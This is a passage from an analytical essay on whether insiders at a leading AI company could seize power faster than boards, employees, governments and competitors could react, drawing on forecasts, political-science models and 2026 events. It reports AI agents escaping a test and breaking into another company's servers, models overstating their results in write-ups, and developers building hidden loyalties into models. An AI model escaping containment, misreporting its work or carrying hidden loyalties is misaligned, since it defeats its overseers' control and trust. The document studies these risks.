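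In the emergency case, the biggest problem is how long it takes to notice. If an opponent needs 16 weeks to notice, that alone uses up the shortest window. Governments could agree in advance on what they would do, which might save the four weeks spent agreeing, but the response would still take 20 weeks.

The AI-aided response rests on the most generous assumptions, though it appears to leave time to spare. AI could search a company's records far faster than human inspectors, compare possible responses and draft the legal orders, but it couldn't make a minister willing to risk a fight with the country's most valuable company. Officials would also need good models of their own, and the best ones might belong to the developer they were investigating. If they used that developer's models, they would have to worry about the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes.

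Nobody knows how long insiders would need, so a faster response improves the odds of arriving in time but doesn't guarantee it. In an invented example where insiders are equally likely to need anything from 10 to 60 weeks, a 24-week response arrives in time 72% of the time and a 20-week response 80% of the time, so each week saved adds two percentage points. Even small improvements in response time could therefore be worth having.

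Competitors could change the result without meaning to oppose anyone. If the second developer is ten weeks behind, it will have an equally capable model ten weeks after the insiders get a dangerous one. Insiders whose plan takes 16 weeks would then have to carry out the last six while another company has similar tools. That company might use them to warn the government or strengthen its defences, or its own leaders might be tempted to try the same thing.

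Developers can also give others more time by slowing down. By December 2026, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. OpenAI had joined the call for a slower pace but had given no details. Two weeks would add substantially to a 16-week window. However, a company's leaders can cancel a voluntary wait, and insiders who meant to seize power would have a strong reason to.

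### How fast AI research is moving

The best measurement of the pace comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

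METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may not generalise well to messier work. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even a doubling would matter for the timing test, because a 16-week delay in reporting would then hide 32 weeks of progress at the old pace.

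This assessment led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts sharply. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By that they mean roughly AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, less than 14 months away. If they are right, a response as slow as past antitrust cases would come too late, and an emergency response would need to be ready soon.

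There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the dates. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone that they now infer for November. Their various methods put the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group has therefore overestimated the pace of some developments and underestimated that of others.

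The size of the revision is worrying in itself, though. The forecasters follow AI progress full time and have built detailed models of it, yet a change at one company surprised them within a few months. Legislators who were waiting for them to settle on a date would have seen little reason to hurry in August, then found in November that they had perhaps a year left.

Christiano has changed his mind too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with AI systems possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. His warning is about AI systems acting for themselves, so it isn't a retraction of his 2019 argument that a company would struggle to outgrow everyone else. But the progress he predicts would leave much less time for anyone to act.

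Even when a threshold is written down in advance, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it might meet that threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. In the timing test, such a dispute adds to the time needed to agree, even after everyone involved has noticed the same thing.

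*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gives the main evidence on the other side. In this October 2026 summary, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to improve a trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly by copying older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

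Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still didn't fully match it. The test covers one invention and only models that were on sale, so we can't infer from it what a developer's unreleased models could do.

The Epoch result is compatible with METR's, because AI that writes code and runs experiments quickly can double a research team's pace without being able to replace the team. But the two results suggest different things about insiders. A developer that has sped up this much but still needs its researchers has many people who know what it is doing. The most extreme forecasts, such as Davidson's, apply only once the developer no longer needs them.

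### How far behind everyone else is

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for a coup than most abilities do.

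These gaps are short by the standards of the industrial era, and they support Christiano's expectation that others would stay close behind. They are much shorter than the one or two years Forethought gave for poorer groups to match a frontier model. If a developer planned to use its lead over several years, many other people would have similar tools long before it finished.

But the figures compare open models with closed models that anyone can buy, and insiders would be using something better. If a company kept a model to itself for six months before selling it, an open model three months behind the best one on sale would be about nine months behind what insiders had. If the company stopped releasing its best models, open models would catch up with its old products, and the published gap would shrink while the real one grew. A shrinking open-weight lag could therefore mean that abilities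 are spreading or that the leaders are holding more back.

Each month of delay also puts a competitor further behind as research speeds up. If research is now twice as fast, a competitor three months behind trails by as much progress as one six months behind did before. A group that downloads a model also needs chips to run it. A small group with a model almost as good as the leader's might be able to run only a few hundred copies, while the leader runs a million.

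### Do institutions set the pace?

Researchers also disagree about whether all this research speed would quickly become power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to limit their effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

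Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests are good evidence of AI's ability to automate research. Most of those tests use tasks where success is easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. METR's finding of a doubling applies mainly to well-defined tasks, so this criticism bears directly on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which rely on METR's evidence more than any other.

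Slow institutions delay both sides, so their effect on the timing test isn't obvious. Suppose insiders would need 16 weeks if they could act freely but a year if they had to work through banks, ministries and suppliers. The 24-week emergency response would be too late in the first case but in time in the second. But the response depends on regulators and courts, and if they are slow too, it could easily take more than a year.

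The insiders' advantage would be greatest where they could bypass other people's institutions and their opponents couldn't. A company that wants to sell a drug has to wait for clinical trials, but one whose models can break into a defence ministry's network doesn't need the ministry's permission. It would still need people or machines to carry out its orders once it had access.

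## Whether colleagues, boards and employees would resist

As long as insiders need other people to carry out a power grab, those people will probably notice it before anyone outside the company does. An engineer might find that the chief executive has a version of the best model with no safeguards and no record of its use. A director might find that managers have stopped answering questions about where the chips are going. Either could notice the same day, long before an outside evaluator such as METR could publish a review.

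Colleagues, board members and employees may not resist even if they see warning signs. Each sign has innocent explanations, and each person sees only a few. Someone who objects alone risks their career, and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, and will probably achieve nothing unless others object too. Political scientists have studied much the same problem in dictatorships, where the leader's allies are often the only people close enough to act.

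### Allies who can only rebel

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), modelled a dictator who governs with a group of allies and can take more power at their expense. No court stands above them, so the allies' only protection is the threat of a coup. The model works roughly like this:

1. The leader decides whether to grab more power.
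2. The allies get an unreliable sign of what happened. They may miss a real grab, and an innocent leader may look guilty.
3. The allies either accept the situation or attempt a coup, which may fail.
4. If a grab succeeds, the leader is stronger in the next round, so a coup is less likely to work.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the leader's allies can still credibly threaten to rebel, and established once the leader has gained so much power that they no longer dare to.

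A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threat of a coup can disappear. Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 and a power grab by the leader would cut it to 6. A successful coup would restore it to 10, and a failed one would leave the ally with nothing. Rebelling is then worthwhile only if the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. If the chance is 70%, a leader who expects the allies to notice the grab has good reason to hold back. But if one grab goes unnoticed and lowers the chance to 55%, the allies would accept another 40% cut even if they noticed it.

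Small grabs for power are even harder to punish. An ally who stands to lose only 10% of what they have would need a coup with more than a 90% chance of success to make resisting worthwhile, so a patient leader might take a great deal of power in small steps. Allies who foresee the whole series of grabs have more reason to fight at the start, but they have to risk everything on a prediction of what the leader will do. Like the watcher in Debs and Monteiro's model, allies who act on doubtful signs will also sometimes attack a leader who has not tried to take more power.

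Formal bodies such as parties and legislatures can help a dictator and his allies share power. But *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that this works only when backed by a "crude but credible threat of a rebellion". By the same reasoning, a company's board is a check on its chief executive only if the chief executive would face consequences for ignoring it.

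### How a company differs from a dictatorship

In an AI company, the leader's allies would be directors, senior researchers and large investors. The leader could grab power by taking sole control of the best model or pushing a critic off the board. The allies' equivalent of a coup would be to dismiss the leader or resign en masse.

Rebelling is much safer in a company than in a dictatorship, because courts enforce the company's rules. In dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of leadership changes broke official rules or established conventions and about a third involved overt violence, according to figures that Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite. A director who tries to remove a chief executive and fails will probably just have to leave the board. In the example above, if a failed rebel kept 5 instead of nothing, rebelling would be worthwhile at any chance of success above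 20%. This is a reason to expect more resistance in companies than Svolik's model predicts for dictatorships.

Another difference makes resistance less likely. In Svolik's model, allies resist because the leader is taking power from them. Insiders who tried to seize a country would take power mainly from people outside the company, and could promise their colleagues a share, much as the East India Company's profits reached members of Parliament. The model therefore gives no reason to expect colleagues to rebel on behalf of the public, so they would have to act from conscience or fear of prison.

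Selfish colleagues should also worry that a successful coup leader could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems, as Forethought points out. A promised share of power would be worth little to someone the leader no longer needed.

### Joining whoever seems likely to win

Even people who would like to stop a power grab may go along with one if they expect it to succeed. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. It describes coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers can't easily tell who is winning, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the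 more popular side wins.

Suppose an officer would lose 10 points by ending up on the losing side and gain 2 by staying loyal to the government, whichever side wins. Once the officer thinks a coup has more than a 60% chance of success, joining is the better choice, even though the officer dislikes the coup. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Coups led by high-ranking officers succeed more often, perhaps because people are readier to believe that a general has the army's support.

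Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A thousand employees might all oppose what their chief executive is doing, but if each thinks the others approve, nobody will act. To act, they need to know that the others object, and that the others know it too.

Boix and Svolik think the threat of rebellion by a ruler's allies depends on their real political opportunities rather than on how closely their beliefs match. For employees, that would mean an open letter achieves little unless its signers can also hurt the company.

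### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's employees had both advantages when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The dismissal was reversed in four days, and most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

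The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't convince anyone that the dismissal would last. The letter made Altman's support visible, and each new signature made it safer to sign. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, signed it. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares in doubt.

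This outcome counts strongly against the idea that a board can restrain a chief executive. What it implies about employees is less clear. They clearly had power, since they overruled their company's highest authority in four days, but they used it to bring their leader back.

But nobody had shown them evidence of a power grab. The board barely explained its decision, and a later independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Employees who learned that their chief executive had secretly taken control of the best model might behave quite differently, but they would have to believe it despite the chief executive's denials.

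### Who can overrule whom

Both leading companies have changed their governance since then. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, which makes the foundation less independent. Halting a release also wouldn't by itself stop insiders from using the model inside the company.

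Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share sale, describes the arrangement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains when the founders' control ends.

| Group | Powers | Limits |
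|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Doesn't run the company or set its strategy |
| The seven co-founders | Have 50.1% of votes on general matters and so normally choose the other three directors | Lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Other employees | Vote on certain limited matters | Have no say through these shares on ordinary business |
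| Public shareholders | Have the remaining 49.9% of general votes | Can normally decide a vote only if the founders are deadlocked |

The trust is the most promising check on Anthropic's leaders. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so insiders could not easily win them over with a share of the gains. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. In principle, the directors they appoint could dismiss the chief executive.

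The trustees would first need to know that something was wrong, and they are not in the office every day. The arrangement also depends heavily on who they are. The law researcher Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees.

The trust can also be entitled to a board majority without having one. In early October 2026 it had left one of its four board seats empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the rules before the share sale, says the chief executive could break a tie.

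Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the employees could decide a serious conflict between the founders and the trust. This would protect the trust if employees had lost confidence in the founders, but OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in a similar conflict.

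### Employees who speak up

AI company employees organised again in July 2026, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", which Chwe's work suggests employees would need.

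Many of the companies' leaders agreed with the petition, so it didn't show that employees would defy them. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta came closer to testing this, because its chief scientist signed while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the idea on the same day.

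One person can also raise an alarm quickly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and warned online about the power of AI. About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, members of Congress were calling for urgent action, as *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports. Coxon warned about AI itself, not executives seizing power, but an employee with evidence of such a plot could presumably reach as many people.

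Employees who stay have to consider what happens to people who talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI didn't explain publicly what they had done.

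The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said elsewhere that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. He says senior managers knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

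Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, and the researchers may have honestly believed that they were following the rules. Either way, employees who don't know what could get them fired will probably share less, and according to the letter, everyone left at OpenAI is "guessing where the line is". The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it agreed to let METR and three other assessors work inside the company in November.

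### What the law protects

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers. Some employees already had legal protection under California's SB 53, which bars AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must regularly pass the reports to directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

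SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps when the threat comes from inside the company. Its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovered a plot might not qualify. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or to METR. The law also defines catastrophic risk mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes control or acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition might not cover an executive personally directing an obedient model to break into a ministry's network.

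Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities about suspected crimes, which would include hacking a government. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report that shareholders are being misled, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when its shares began trading. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act through the proper channels.

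All these laws help mainly after an employee has been punished. Someone who loses a job can sue and may get it back or win damages, but this could take years. The laws would also protect employees much less if the insiders succeeded, because the insiders might then control the courts.

### When a company needs fewer people

Employees' power depends on their employer needing them, and some people think AI researchers are in an unusually strong position. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, argues that they may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history". An accomplished AI technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The essay argues that losing such people could ruin a company, so its leaders have to listen to them, and gives Altman's return as an example.

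The essay also concedes that leaders control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that others will replace anyone who resigns. Automated AI research would also end the scarcity that gives employees their power. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers push for ethical limits, but managers decide that these would hurt productivity. The chief executive can later tell the system to build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, which can pass them on to their successors without any human knowing.

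Employees' power to refuse may not decline smoothly as AI takes over their work. Suppose 80% of a company's researchers walk out. If people do all the research, output falls by about 80%. If AI does nine-tenths of it and could easily take over the rest, output falls by only 8%, and only until AI takes over. But if AI can't do the remaining tenth and all the other research depends on it, output could still fall by 80%. A few people with essential skills might therefore keep a great deal of power until shortly before the company can do without them. However, a chief executive would find it easier to choose a few people for their loyalty, or pay them for it, than to do the same with a large staff.

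In late 2026 AI companies still needed their researchers. Epoch AI's test suggests that the models then on sale couldn't replace them, so a walkout would probably have hurt the companies badly. Nobody knows how long companies will keep needing them.

Even a junior employee whom the company could replace tomorrow can tell a regulator what is happening, as long as the employee knows about it. Employees could therefore lose the power to stop the work well before they lose the ability to expose it. They lose that ability when AI systems do the work out of human sight, or when the few people who can see it are all taking part in the plan.

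AI systems could also refuse in place of people. Forethought recommends that developers train the systems that do AI research to reject attempts to get around security or insert hidden loyalties. But the leaders this is meant to restrain also control the training, so without other safeguards a chief executive could order a version that doesn't refuse. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against senior executives, and independent groups that test the models.

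## Whether the home government, competitors and the public would act

A developer that no longer needed its staff would still be subject to a government with courts, police and an army. That government could in principle stop the developer faster than anyone else. Competitors have no authority over the leading developer, but they can shrink its lead. The public can vote, bring lawsuits and have some say over where companies build data centres.

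What prompts the home government, competitors and the public to act matters a great deal. If a government punishes only the companies that defy it, insiders can avoid punishment by cooperating while their power grows.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The clearest case of the US government acting against a leading AI developer grew out of a contract dispute that began in late 2025. The US military had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic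 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

On 3 March, a week after the meeting, Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude companies whose products could expose it to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials gave themselves 180 days to remove Claude from military systems and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the federal government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

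Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the two wider bans, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

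On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In April the court had refused to suspend it during the case, weighing the military's needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and was still waiting for an answer in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

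### Did Hegseth punish power or disobedience?

There is some evidence that the Pentagon was worried about the power Anthropic's control over Claude gave it over the military. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever.

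But every developer that sells its own models has this power, and Hegseth labelled only the one that refused his terms. The appeals court also treated the refusal as the reason, rejecting the retaliation claim because the department had acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term" rather than on the company's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations says the label appears to have been an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies.

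The government punished Anthropic mostly for disobedience. A developer with a far bigger lead could have kept its contracts by agreeing to "all lawful uses". The punishment also left most of Anthropic's power intact. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, but nobody stopped it from buying chips, training stronger models or using them internally, and it went public in November.

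The company in this dispute can also be seen as a check on the government. An official planning a coup would find a model without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons very useful, and a government that can make every developer drop its restrictions can remove one obstacle to misuse by its own leaders. This doesn't mean Hegseth had any such plan.

### What the government could stop

The Pentagon used only one of the government's weaker tools. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other tools, including antitrust suits, mandatory safety tests, limits on access to chips and cutting off companies' electricity. The table's times for blacklisting and a break-up come from real cases, and the other times are rough judgements.

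| Government action | What it could stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting | Sales to the government and its contractors | A week, then up to six months to replace the software |
| Restricting chip sales | Growth in computing power, but not use of the chips a company already has | Months |
| Cutting off electricity | Training and internal use at that site, until backup generators take over | Hours |
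| Searches and arrests | The insiders themselves | Days, once officials have evidence of a crime |
| Breaking up the company | One group's control of all its models | Years |

The fast tools in the table would be enough to stop insiders even within the 16-week window used earlier, if officials knew whom to stop and wanted to stop them. However, the tools that can affect an internal model are the ones the government has the least practice using against AI developers. Officials would need legal authority to switch off a data centre, and the company's lawyers would challenge the order in court the same day.

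Courts slow down a government whatever its motives. Judge Lin's ruling protected a company from an angry administration, but insiders planning to seize power could ask for the same protection, and would no doubt call the government vindictive. A judge would have to decide quickly, perhaps on secret evidence. The Washington ruling makes it easier for the government to act, since the majority held that it doesn't need to show that the company has a bad motive. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

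### From "hoax" to task force

The US government's wider policy changed considerably in 2026, though less than the headlines suggest. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

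Trump replied on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This is a version of the strong claim about counter-coalitions, with the president in place of the coalition. It depends on the president noticing a dangerous company, wanting to stop it and not working with it.

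Within three weeks the administration had done more than this reply suggested it would. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, though Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies that week, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'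 led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The members of Trump's task force are powerful and could move quickly if they agreed. But as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out, Trump didn't say what powers the task force would have or what it would do. The task force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so its members have little reason to be alarmed that an American developer is pulling ahead of everyone else, and might well be pleased.

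Trump's position was still unclear in November. Early in the month he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

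Hacking incidents, warnings from executives and an approaching election may all have helped change his mind, to the extent that it changed. They came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each one mattered. None of them was about a single company becoming too powerful. The episode shows that a government can go from dismissing a danger to organising around it in 20 days, much faster than the history of antitrust would suggest, though it could also go back just as fast.

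### Whether insiders could win the government over

The most serious objection to relying on the home government is that insiders may be able to capture it without a fight. They could make officials dependent on the company's models, lobby them, or persuade them that the company's success is the nation's success. The government, otherwise the strongest check on the company, would then protect it. The events of 2026 partly test the premises behind each of these routes to capture.

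The most obvious reason a home government might not act against an AI developer is that it depends on the developer. Segal notes that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do and are "indispensable partners" for states. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for AI research outside defence in 2025. Most governments couldn't build their own replacement on a budget like the federal government's.

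Yet the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while using Claude in its operations in Iran, so dependence didn't make the company untouchable. This was probably because other companies had models nearly as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry values the leader's model at 100 and the next best at 90. It would lose 10 by dropping the leader, which it might accept in order to discipline a supplier. If the next best model were worth only 40, it would lose 60. The Pentagon's decision is therefore evidence of how a government behaves when the leader is a little ahead. The worry about insiders begins when the leader is far ahead, where this evidence is least useful.

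The record on lobbying is mixed. Executives have access to officials. In the summer of 2026 Altman met with the administration in Washington and mainly discussed the abilities of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. This supports the first premise, since officials heard about an internal model before the public could use it. But a company would also do this if it wanted officials to see its strongest model as their own. Trump's task force plans to consult AI companies as well as consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

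But access didn't get the executives what they asked for. In September, several heads of leading developers asked for more oversight, and Trump refused and mocked their business sense. The same day, he called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. This may be capture by the part of the industry that sells chips, or the two men may simply have agreed already. Either way, AI companies don't all want the same thing, and each has a reason to tell officials when a competitor is getting special treatment.

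Shared aims are harder to dismiss than dependence or lobbying, because an official can honestly believe, without being bribed or deceived, that the country must beat China and that one company offers the best chance. Singh and Reuel describe how states strengthen their own AI companies by promoting them as national champions, shielding them from antitrust law and giving them priority for chips and electricity. They criticise earlier research for treating states and companies as natural enemies. The chairman of the US agency that would investigate a dominant AI developer now also helps to lead a task force charged with keeping American AI dominant. He may manage both duties well, but they would conflict if American dominance in AI rested on a single dominant company.

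The objection also assumes that winning over a few officials is enough to win over the government. In the United States it isn't quite enough, because judges, Congress and the states can act separately. California passed SB 53 while the federal government was resisting regulation, and Judge Lin overruled the president. But these bodies are slow, and insiders with the president's support would control the government's faster tools, or at least know that nobody would use them.

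A captured administration might even use the supply-chain law against the developer's competitors. Under the Washington court's reading, it wouldn't need to show that a competitor had bad motives before excluding that company from military contracts. The competitor would probably sue and might win, but Anthropic's two cases took more than five months to produce a first final ruling.

Officials have a strong reason to resist capture because they might be the next targets. This offers no protection when officials and insiders intend to share power, and it assumes that officials can tell in advance whether insiders would share power with them or turn on them.

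On the whole, the objection holds, though in a weaker form than people often give it. There is little sign that any AI company had captured the US government by late 2026, and Anthropic had plainly failed to. But insiders only need the government to hesitate for as long as their plan takes, even if it isn't loyal to them. An administration could easily hesitate for a year if it admires the company, relies on it and fears China.

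### How competitors shrink a lead

A competitor can end the leader's exclusive access by catching up. It can discover the leader's methods for itself, hire people who know them, or use distillation, which means asking the leader's model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation is cheaper than original research, but it works only on a model that the competitor can question, so a competitor can't distill the leader's best model if the leader keeps it inside the company.

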